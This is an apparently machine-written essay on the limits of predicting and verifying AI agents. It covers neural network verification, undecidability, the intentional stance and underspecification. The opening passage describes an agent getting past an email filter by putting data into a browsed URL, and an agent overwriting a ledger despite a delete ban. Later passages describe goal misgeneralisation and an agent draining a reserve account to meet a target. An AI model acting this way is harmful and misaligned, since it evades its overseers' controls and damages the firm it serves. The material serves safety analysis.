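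McCann, of the company Mashin, acknowledges that such a gate enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. McCann's own example suggests that this limitation is serious. An agent whose outgoing emails are filtered retrieves sensitive data, puts it into a web address and opens the address in its browser. In McCann's design, the browser request also goes through the gate. But if the agent has permission to browse, a permission check will let the request through, and stopping it would require judging what the address contains. Similarly, an agent that is forbidden to delete files might overwrite the firm's ledger with a blank page.

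Some recent papers apply Rice's theorem to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broad ability. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that no procedure can reliably certify that a system is an AGI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of every AGI, but grants that the question is decidable for one fixed, finite system, although the work may be prohibitive. The paper argues that the impossibility returns for a system that rewrites itself, because the system might turn into any finite configuration and the guarantee would have to cover them all. If the owner freezes each version and checks the next one before release, each check has to cover only one fixed system.

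The motorway car's vision network is a single fixed system of this kind. On digital hardware it has a finite number of possible inputs and performs a fixed number of operations on each, so a computer could in principle try them all. In practice this would take far too much computation, because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a small icon, has roughly $10^{7398}$ possible versions.

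### The cost of checking a fixed network

Verification tools save work by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units), which compute $\max(0, z)$, so they pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Consider a network with one input and two such units:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ stays below 1.5 for every $x$ between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the claim. A tool would therefore split the problem by the sign of $x$. If $x$ is positive or zero, the second unit gives zero and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first unit gives zero and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. The two cases together prove the claim for infinitely many inputs.

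A network with $n$ ReLU units may have $2^n$ cases to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but a fast method of finding violations in every network would also solve a large family of hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

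The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has a form such as "this variable is true, or that one is false, or that one is true". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describes a benchmark that turns such a list into a ReLU network. One half of the network evaluates the conditions, and the other half rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. The network violates its specification on some input exactly when the conditions can all be true together, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

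Practical networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to $2^{300}$ (about $2 \times 10^{90}$) cases. Earlier specialised tools had coped with only 10 to 20 ReLUs. After the program had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often settled the rest. For 41 of the networks, the researchers proved that "clear of conflict" never scores worse than a set threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This took about 110 hours of computing, and the checks on the other four networks ran out of time. Another check found an input for which a network's output contradicted the table of advice it was meant to replace.

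By 2026, the competition allowed about two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters.

The 94% describes problems that researchers had chosen or adapted for such tools, within set time limits. For instance, researchers shrank two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, to make verification feasible. Each ended up with fewer than 80,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Another set of problems used image classifiers trained specifically to make proofs easier. With 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks. One of these classifiers labelled 85% of ordinary test images correctly, but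 the tool could prove the label stable for only 60% of the images.

"Stable" here typically means only that the tool has proved that the network gives one particular picture the same label even if every pixel changes slightly, for example by one step on a brightness scale of 255. If the tool proved this for a photograph of a lorry, the car's engineers would know that faint noise cannot change that photograph's label, but they would learn nothing about how the network would label the next lorry.

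### Irreducibility, emergence, opacity and chaos

People often mention several other obstacles to prediction in the same breath as undecidability, although they are different from it and from one another.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by carrying out its steps. His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed local rule. Finding row 1,000 of an irreducible automaton means computing the 999 rows before it. A computer does that in a moment, so the question is decidable. Undecidability arises only for questions without a time limit, such as whether a pattern will ever appear. Coarse predictions about an irreducible process can still be reliable, just as the speed limiter caps the car's speed whatever the learned software requests.

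Irreducibility is therefore a minor problem for predicting the invoice agent's behaviour. The firm can run a copy on today's mailbox in minutes, but it cannot yet run one on next month's because nobody has written those emails.

The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) used a related idea to define weak emergence. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the external conditions but can be derived only by simulation. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, a pattern of five cells called the R-pentomino grows and shifts for 1,103 generations before it settles into repetition. People found that number by running the pattern. Weak emergence concerns how the parts relate to the whole, and unlike undecidability, it comes with a method for getting the answer. Engineers may face a question of this type if they ask whether a hundred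 copies of the motorway car would cause stop-and-go waves in traffic. They could know each car's policy perfectly and still have to simulate the traffic.

Another philosopher, Paul Humphreys (2009), calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that is relevant to knowing its result. The opacity is essential if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Unlike undecidability, opacity depends on the observer. The billions of multiplications behind one of the invoice agent's payments are opaque to its owner, even though the owner could repeat them all on a computer and get the right answer. Better tools for inspecting networks might reduce the opacity without shortening the computation.

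Sensitive dependence on initial conditions, or chaos, is a problem of measurement. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, writes the time for which a prediction stays useful as

$$T(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \frac{\delta}{C\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the initial measurement, $\delta$ the largest error we can accept, $\lambda$ the rate of growth and $C$ a constant. Suppose errors in predicting the positions of cars in dense traffic double every second, and take $C$ as 1. If we know the positions to within a centimetre and can accept an error of one metre, the prediction lasts about 6.6 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it by only about ten seconds.

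Ganguly rightly treats this limit as independent of the limits on formal proof. A chaotic system may follow a simple equation, and anyone who knew its starting state exactly could compute its state at any later step. The car's surroundings don't come close to meeting that condition, but a saved software agent does, because its state consists of digits that the firm can copy without error.

### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

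Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the stronger claim that for any truly autonomous system, some questions about its future behaviour are undecidable. If that were true, the invoice agent would be hard to predict simply because it is autonomous, and no engineering could remove the difficulty.

Azadi's definition of autonomy has three conditions: the system's internal state must depend on more than its immediate inputs, its actions must come partly from its own internal logic, and it must both read from and write to its environment. A heating controller with a timer meets all three. It records how long the boiler has been on, switches it off partly on that basis, measures the temperature and changes it. Autonomy in this sense does not make a system undecidable, because an engineer could list the controller's possible states on a sheet of paper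 and answer any question about what it will do at a given series of temperatures.

The undecidability comes from an extra premise in Azadi's first theorem, that the systems also aim to achieve "arbitrary goal states". In the proof, the environment provides unlimited memory, and the agent's internal rules copy those of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This shows that some systems meeting the definition are undecidable, but not that all of them are. The next theorem states the main result without the extra premise, although its proof relies on the construction that used it.

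Azadi goes on to claim that undecidability brings computational irreducibility with it, and the definition of irreducibility has a problem of its own. It requires that for almost every input $i$ to a process $P$,

$$K(P(i) \mid i) \ge \text{time}_P(i) - c,$$

where $K(P(i) \mid i)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the output when given the input, the time is the number of steps that $P$ takes, and $c$ is a constant. But the program for $P$ is itself such a program. So $K$ can never exceed the length of that program by more than a constant, however long it runs. Only processes with a bounded running time can satisfy the inequality, and these are the opposite of what Azadi wants to describe.

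The paper also asserts that artificial systems cannot have genuine autonomy, so by its own account the main result may not apply to cars or software agents. A weaker claim still holds. An agent that has unlimited storage and can write and run its own code can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can answer every question about what such agents eventually do. The same is true of programs in an ordinary programming language, which nobody would call autonomous.

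### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is doubt about the result of a computation that nobody has carried out. It remains even if the owner of the invoice agent has the agent's complete state, its seed and the exact text of the next invoice. Before running the agent, the owner might still think there is a 90% chance that it will pay the right amount.

Standard probability theory cannot represent such doubt, because it requires a reasoner to give probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what they already know. An ideal reasoner with the owner's information would therefore be certain whether the payment will be made. In the earlier equation for splitting uncertainty, the total $H(Y \mid D)$ is zero because the data $D$ determine the outcome $Y$. The equation does not account for the owner's actual uncertainty, which is 0.47 bits at 90%.

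The 90% estimate can still be reasonable. If the agent has read 90 out of 100 similar invoices correctly, its record is good evidence about a computation that would take the owner years to do by hand. The owner can remove the doubt by running the program, which requires no new information about the world.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues formalised such beliefs in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns each mathematical statement a probability, which serves as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true, and revises these probabilities as it works through more proofs. They required that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss. They proved that probabilities meeting this standard eventually become consistent with one another, and that the algorithm can learn patterns in the results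 of computations before it has time to carry them out. For example, if no efficient method can distinguish the digits of some number from random ones, the probability assigned to "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%.

This shows that careful reasoning about unfinished computations is possible in principle. It offers the owner little practical help, because the guarantees describe behaviour in the long run and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

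### What formal verification proves

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a written specification. The result has the form

$$E \wedge M \Rightarrow \varphi,$$

where $M$ describes the system, $E$ states what the proof assumes about the environment, and $\varphi$ is the specification. If the proof is sound, no input within the assumptions is an exception, which is more than any number of successful tests can show. What remains uncertain is whether $E$, $M$ and $\varphi$ match the real world and what people want from the system.

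The specification may be wrong. Katz and colleagues checked whether the ACAS Xu networks ever rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and found that 35 of 36 networks sometimes did. The team later judged this acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, which may have been to turn. The proof attempt had worked properly, but people's view of what the networks should do had changed. Katz and colleagues did not establish whether an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision, and left that for later work.

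The environment is often harder to describe than the system. One problem in the 2026 competition concerns the stability of a small drone controlled by a network. To keep the mathematics manageable, its proposers replaced the equations of flight with another small network trained to imitate them, so a proof covers the imitation rather than the equations themselves. In another problem, a network steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, and a second network generates the camera images from four numbers. The proof then covers every image that the generator can produce. If engineers checked the motorway car in this way, with a generator that produced only ordinary lorries, the proof would not cover the lorry with a photograph of an empty road on its doors, which is a case of ontological uncertainty.

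The running program may also differ from the model. Many proofs treat a network's calculations as exact arithmetic, but real chips round their results. Ladner and colleagues note that in borderline cases, whether an input violates the specification can depend on such details. Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

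These gaps are easier to close for simple components. The car's speed limiter is a few lines of conventional code, so engineers can prove that it cuts the power whenever the measured speed exceeds 110 km/h. They then have to make sure that the speed sensor is accurate, that the processor runs the code they verified and that the wheels, which a mechanic can measure, are the size the code assumes.

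## Predicting an agent from its goals and its past choices

Nobody can tell from the weights of the invoice agent's language model what the agent will do when a supplier emails to say that its bank details have changed. The firm's owner can still make a reasonable guess by asking what a person who wanted to pay the right supplier would do after reading that email. Such a person would check the new details before sending any money. This method attributes a goal and some information to the agent and ignores its inner workings. People constantly use it to predict each other's behaviour, and it often works on machines too.

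### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) compares three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an opponent traces the machine's electrical state forward using the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions and assumes that nothing breaks. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the opponent assumes that the machine will pick the most rational move given its goals, the rules and the information it has, then works out which move that is.

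Ten years later, Dennett (1981) set out the steps in *True Believers*. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule of thumb, the observer assumes the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The observer then predicts that the system will act to further its goals in light of those beliefs.

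This method works even if the machine has no mind. Dennett argued in 1971 that an observer makes the same predictions whether or not the machine literally has beliefs and desires. By 1981 he held the stronger view that a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict it this way, but the owner of the invoice agent can use the method without deciding whether he was right.

However, attributing a goal to a system does not always help to predict its behaviour. Dennett's example is a lectern that never moves because it supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world. The prediction is correct, but the desire was made up to fit what everybody already knew. An owner who concludes from a strange payment that the agent "must have wanted" to clear the backlog is doing much the same, unless that explanation also predicts something new about the next payment.

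The intentional stance works best for coarse predictions. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are reasonable, so the stance can narrow the options without identifying the move that will be played. It can't predict a stock trader's exact trades, but an observer may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today. Dennett also imagines a contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle. They overhear a phone call in which a woman learns that someone is bringing his boss home within the hour and asks him to buy wine on the way. Both predict that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The human needs only the phone call to predict this, while the Martian needs a huge calculation that includes the braking at a junction five miles away.

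According to Dennett, such predictions can fail because the observer is wrong about the system's goals or information, because the goals don't favour any one action, or because the observer is worse than the system at finding the best action. A design flaw may also make the system do something no rational agent in its place would do. The owner who expects the agent to check the new bank details assumes that it can recognise a common fraud, but the intentional stance provides no evidence that it can.

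### Knowing who will win but not how

An observer less capable than a system may be able to predict the result of its actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI reference site Arbital, names this state after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. The article's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict each of its moves, because they could then have played as well as it did by making those moves, and they weren't that good at chess. But they knew that it would steer towards positions in which it won.

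A person can make the same forecast of two players' moves on each turn and still expect different results. Suppose a human playing against Deep Blue writes down, on every turn, a probability for each move it might make. Someone with no idea what it will play can give each of 20 legal moves 5%, and over many turns, moves given 5% will be played about 5% of the time. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks its moves at random using the human's probabilities. On any single turn, the human gives the same probabilities for both players' moves, but expects a much easier game against RandomBlue.

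If Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought unlikely, it has probably found something the opponent missed, and the opponent's prospects are worse than they seemed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Arbital attributes the discrepancy to a lack of computing power, which makes it a case of logical uncertainty. The opponent can't follow every possible move to the end of the game, so relies on knowing Deep Blue's goal and skill instead.

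*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but confidently expects to reach the airport. That confidence requires knowing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city well enough.

Readers of the essay replied that a pinball reliably ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine without any intelligence, and that a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will come on. The pinball is a poor comparison because someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out where the ball ends up, whereas knowing the odds of every move Deep Blue might make is not enough to work out how its game ends. The thermostat is a closer comparison because it keeps the temperature predictable by measuring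 and correcting each error, so the details of the disturbances hardly matter. The prediction fails when the error cannot be corrected, as on a night too cold for the boiler or, for the visitor, on a day when floods have closed every road to the airport.

Even a well-founded prediction from an agent's goal covers only what the goal specifies. The visitor can count on reaching the airport but not on the friend keeping to the speed limit. In chess this hardly matters, because the rules exclude harmful moves and nobody minds how the game is won. But an owner can be sure that the invoice agent will pay every bill by the 30th without knowing whether it will empty the reserve account to do so. Yampolskiy (2019) writes in *Unpredictability of AI* that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state and that the great majority of them are unsafe.

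### Can anyone predict a smarter agent?

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, turned Vinge's difficulty into an impossibility proof. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

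The proof shows at most that no person can predict *every* decision, so a person might still predict nearly all of them. For example, a beginner can predict a grandmaster's reply when only one legal move gets the king out of check. Arbital also notes that in a very simple, closed domain people may already know the best play, as they do in noughts and crosses, and then no player can make a smarter move than they can predict.

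It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. If a system settles on a plan in a second and carries it out over the following year, a team of slower thinkers has months to work out the later stages. People can also use tools. A hopeless chess player with a second copy of a chess program, in the same state and with no randomness, can run the copy to find the program's next move exactly. The person and the copy together match the program's decisions, but this doesn't contradict the definition, which compares the system with people who have no copy of it. The method is risky, though, because a copy of a dangerous system may be just as dangerous.

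The proof also concerns actions, not outcomes or general properties, as Yampolskiy acknowledges. He writes that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps. Among the views he reviews on what will stay predictable, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people will influence the values of superintelligent systems and could then use those values to predict roughly what kind of world the systems would bring about. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed starting with whatever the laws of physics rule out. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some computationally irreducible processes are predictable, and even reducible, when the fine detail is ignored.

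Yampolskiy's proof doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe. The motorway car's speed limiter would still work if the learned software were far smarter than any engineer, provided the software couldn't bypass it.

In an essay on what they call the prediction problem, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that outcomes can't be predicted with certainty either. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain the result of its own deliberation before going through it. Suppose a procedure simpler than the system could predict with certainty whether the system's behaviour would lead to acceptable outcomes. A sufficiently intelligent system could then run the procedure on itself and learn the result of its deliberation without deliberating. This contradicts the assumption, so they conclude that no such procedure can exist.

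They offer the assumption as intuitively plausible, without proof, and concede that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, which people constantly make about themselves, as when someone is fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner. They also allow that a predictor might be more complex than the system, though they worry that such a predictor could itself need predicting. Some outcomes, such as the car's top speed, don't depend on deliberation.

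### Where knowledge of the goal comes from

In the same essay, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody is entitled to assume they know a system's utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome. This is their reply to the claim that safety doesn't require predicting behaviour if we know that this function agrees with ours. If the function summarises what the system tends to do, then knowing it already means knowing the behaviour. If the system acquired it in training, the trainers may be wrong about what it acquired. For example, a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze might start colouring the floor red once it gets hold of some paint. Engineers would know a function they had written by hand, but the most capable systems don't contain one.

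A record of what a system has done is evidence about what it will do next, just as a friend's record of punctuality is evidence about whether they will be on time. Using that record is not circular, so the objection to summaries of behaviour is too hasty. It is harder to say how far the evidence extends, and in particular whether choices made under one set of conditions determine the choices made under another.

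### What an observer can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind answer this question precisely for one kind of agent. They assume that the agent acts as if guided by a world model, a set of equations for how each quantity in its surroundings depends on the others and on hidden factors. The equations also determine what would happen if someone set one of the quantities to a particular value. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its model. The model must reproduce the agent's choices, but it need not resemble anything inside the machine.

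They also assume that the agent is "grounded" in its training environment, meaning that for every action available there, its model assigns each outcome its true probability. The observer knows these probabilities too, from watching which situations the agent met, what it did and what utility resulted. So the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent is competent, which was all the airport visitor needed, but doesn't know what the agent's model implies about conditions outside training.

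When the conditions change, the agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action because another does better in every world model that fits the observations. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all actions but one.

The paper's main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and utility is 1 if the patient gets well and 0 otherwise. Hidden factors such as fitness divide patients into five equally common types, which neither the system nor the observer can see. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. The table shows two world models that the system might have, here called A and B. Each pair of entries gives whether the patient gets well with treatment 0 and with treatment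 1.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | In training (A and B) | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| **Expected utility** | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

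In training, the two models agree about every patient, so no record, however long, can distinguish them. With the drug, a system with model A expects a utility of 0.2 from treatment 0 and 0.8 from treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 1, while a system with model B expects 0.8 and 0.4 and chooses treatment 0. Model A is correct in the paper's set-up, so a system with model B would have been right about everything in training and would then choose the treatment that cures one patient in five over the one that cures four in five.

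The ambiguity comes from types 2, 3 and 5, which never had blood pressure 1 in training, so any assumption about how they would respond fits the data. Types 1 and 4 have blood pressure 1 anyway, so the drug makes no difference to them and both models must predict the same results as in training.

### Why it helps if the condition was common in training

Theorem 1 in the paper gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out an action after somebody fixes a quantity at a known value. For the medical system, let $p$ be the share of training patients with blood pressure 1, and let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the success rates of the two treatments among those patients. The observer can rule out treatment 0 if and only if

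$$\underbrace{p\,s_1}_{\text{worst case for treatment 1}} - \underbrace{\left(p\,s_0 + 1 - p\right)}_{\text{best case for treatment 0}} > 0.$$

In the worst case, treatment 1 fails for everyone whose response is unknown, and treatment 0 cures them all. The larger $p$ is, the fewer patients have unknown responses. Here $p$ is 0.4, $s_1$ is 1 and $s_0$ is 0.5, so the left side is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$. Swapping the treatments gives $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. With no data, both numbers would be −1, so the observations have narrowed the range. But neither number is positive, so the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

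Rearranging the inequality gives

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + s_1 - s_0}.$$

With the example's success rates, the observer can rule out treatment 0 once blood pressure 1 occurs in more than two thirds of training cases. If the treatments had succeeded for 90% and 80% of these patients, blood pressure 1 would have to occur in more than 91% of training cases. Because there are only two treatments, ruling one out tells the observer which one the agent will choose, so weak and strong predictability coincide in this example.

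Whenever the inequality fails, there are two world models that fit all the observations but lead to different choices. No analysis of the same observations can decide between them without a further assumption. The theorem helps least with new conditions, which is where people most need it. A condition that made up nine tenths of training is hardly new, and if a condition never occurred in training, $p$ is zero and the observer can't rule out anything.

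But the theorem is about guarantees, and an observer may settle for a probability. The table has six unknown entries, for the responses of types 2, 3 and 5 to the two treatments, and they can be filled in 64 ways. If all 64 are equally likely, there is a 66% chance that the system will prefer treatment 1, an 11% chance that it will prefer treatment 0, and a 23% chance that it will expect the same from both. This forecast is useful, but it depends on the observer's assumption of equal weights, which the training data can't confirm. Machine learning researchers call the general problem underspecification.

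### Other changes and weaker assumptions

Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds, for instance when experimenters have fixed some of the relevant quantities in some of those environments. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, no record of its behaviour lets an observer rule out any action.

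In an intermediate case, hospitals use the system for older patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure 1, against 40% in training. The bounds are worse than for the drug, which gives everybody blood pressure 1, even though the drug changes blood pressure in more patients. The observer knows exactly how the drug sets blood pressure, but for the older patients knows only the new proportion, and whatever changed it may also have changed how they respond to treatment.

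The researchers then relax their other assumptions. The table gives each treatment's worst-case advantage over the other. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's worst-case advantage is above zero.

| What the observer knows | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fixed at 1, agent exactly grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
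| The same as the first row, but the agent pursues a related goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Only the new proportion with blood pressure 1 | −0.55 | −1 |

The figures in the second row come from random sampling, which can miss the worst case. Calculating the worst case directly gives −0.6 and −0.9 if each treatment's probabilities can be off by that much.

An agent might also act on a difference in utility only if the difference is large enough. The observer then has to show that one treatment's advantage exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, blood pressure 1 would have to occur in more than 73% of training cases, instead of 67%.

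Doubt about the goal is more serious. In the third row, the system has come to pursue its own measure of health instead of the biomarker that the doctors record. The observer knows only that when the biomarker indicates health, the system's measure also indicates health at least 90% of the time. The worst-case advantage then has the form $0.9q - 1$, where $q$ is a probability, so it is never above zero. The observer therefore can't rule out a treatment from this assumption alone, however common the condition was in training. The observer would also need to know how often the system's measure indicates health in a sick patient. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two measures are related, past choices give no information about the choice under the new conditions.

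The theorem is hard to apply in practice because it requires a record of the agent taking every action in every kind of situation. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes fully deterministic policies, though an agent that explored before settling on a policy might provide such a record. If the motorway car's policy is deterministic and it always brakes for a stationary lorry, the record contains no cases in which it didn't brake and so doesn't meet the requirement.

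### Evidence from inside the system

If people can simulate the new conditions, the simplest remedy is to run the system in them. The doctors could present the medical system with invented patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it picks. If no one can simulate the conditions convincingly, evidence about the system's internal model could help, because the uncertainty is about which model it has.

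Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with assumptions about causal structure. If the observer knows that no hidden factor links blood pressure and recovery once another recorded variable is taken into account, the bounds become strictly tighter. If engineers established the simpler assumption that the system treats blood pressure produced by the drug exactly like blood pressure that was 1 to begin with, the observer could predict its choice with certainty. The system would expect the success rates observed in training, 50% and 100%, and choose treatment 1. More observations of the same kind of patient could not establish that assumption, so the uncertainty is what Young calls mechanism-reducible, meaning that only data from a different source reduces it.

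Some questions about an agent's model can't be answered by watching the agent. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. If 70% of the patient's own group recover, the difference in the chance of recovery according to the agent's model could be anything from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always includes zero, so behaviour can never show that the agent's decisions are unfair according to its model, and the range is too wide to show that they are nearly fair. Questions about harm are a little easier to answer. For treatment 1 in the example, the success rates in training imply that between 0% and 40% of patients fail to recover but would have recovered with treatment 0. In both models the figure is 20%, and all of these patients are of type 3.

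Engineers might look for the world model in a network's internal representations, the patterns of activity that stand for features of its input. For example, they might search for a pattern that tracks expected recovery under each treatment. They may not find one, because the theorem's world model is only a description of the agent's choices. However, Bellot and colleagues cite growing evidence that language models form something like world models.

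Finding such a pattern wouldn't prove that the system uses it. To test that, the engineers would have to alter the pattern and see whether the choice of treatment changes as expected. Even then, they would have tested it only in the conditions they tried, and would still have to infer that the pattern drives the choice for patients on the drug.

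## Why training does not settle behaviour in new conditions

Policies that fit the same training examples and pass the same tests can act differently in conditions that neither the examples nor the tests cover. Because of this underspecification, the policy that training produces may depend on details that developers did not intend to matter, such as the random numbers used at the start of training.

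### How training arrives at one policy

To train the motorway car's vision network, developers choose its design and collect labelled pictures. A program sets the network's weights to small random numbers, runs a batch of pictures through it and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with more batches in random order until the loss stops falling. The developers then check the network on pictures they had held back. A different random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the pictures, so training usually ends with different weights. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) counts this random search for weights among the sources of uncertainty that make traditional safety engineering hard to apply to learned systems.

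A model with only two adjustable numbers can have the same problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of people still susceptible, $N$ the population, $\beta$ the rate of transmission and $D$ the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everybody is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, and the early data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and under 5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues found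 that the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting program started.

### Hume and Goodman

David Hume described this difficulty in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he asked why we expect bread that has nourished us until now to nourish us tomorrow. Logic doesn't require it, since the course of nature could change without contradiction. Nor can we justify the expectation by saying that such expectations have worked well so far, because that assumes the future will resemble the past, which is the point in question. Hume concluded that the expectation comes from habit.

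Nelson Goodman added a second problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Even if the future does resemble the past, we still need to know in what respect. He defined a thing as "grue" if someone has examined it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody has examined it before then and it is blue. Suppose that time is midnight tonight. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits the rule "all emeralds are green" and the rule "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first rule predicts that an emerald first examined tomorrow will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

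We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. Goodman also defined "bleen", with the colours swapped, and pointed out that somebody who grew up with these two words would need to mention a time to define "green". His solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more predictions. A network with random weights has no such history, so something else must determine which of the rules that fit its data it learns.

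The rival rules in machine learning are more ordinary than "grue". If every training picture of a stationary lorry was taken in sunshine, "brake for a stationary lorry" and "brake for a large object with a dark shadow under it" give the same answer for all of those pictures, but different answers when the sky is overcast and the lorry casts no dark shadow.

### Models that differ only in their seed

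D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary pictures held out from training, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures gave little indication of its score on the pixelated ones.

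The increased spread is better evidence of underspecification than the fall in the average. If the training data had simply rewarded a bad rule, every copy should have learned it and had much the same defect. The effect was uneven, though, and the standard deviation was only 0.2 points on photographs of household objects in unusual positions.

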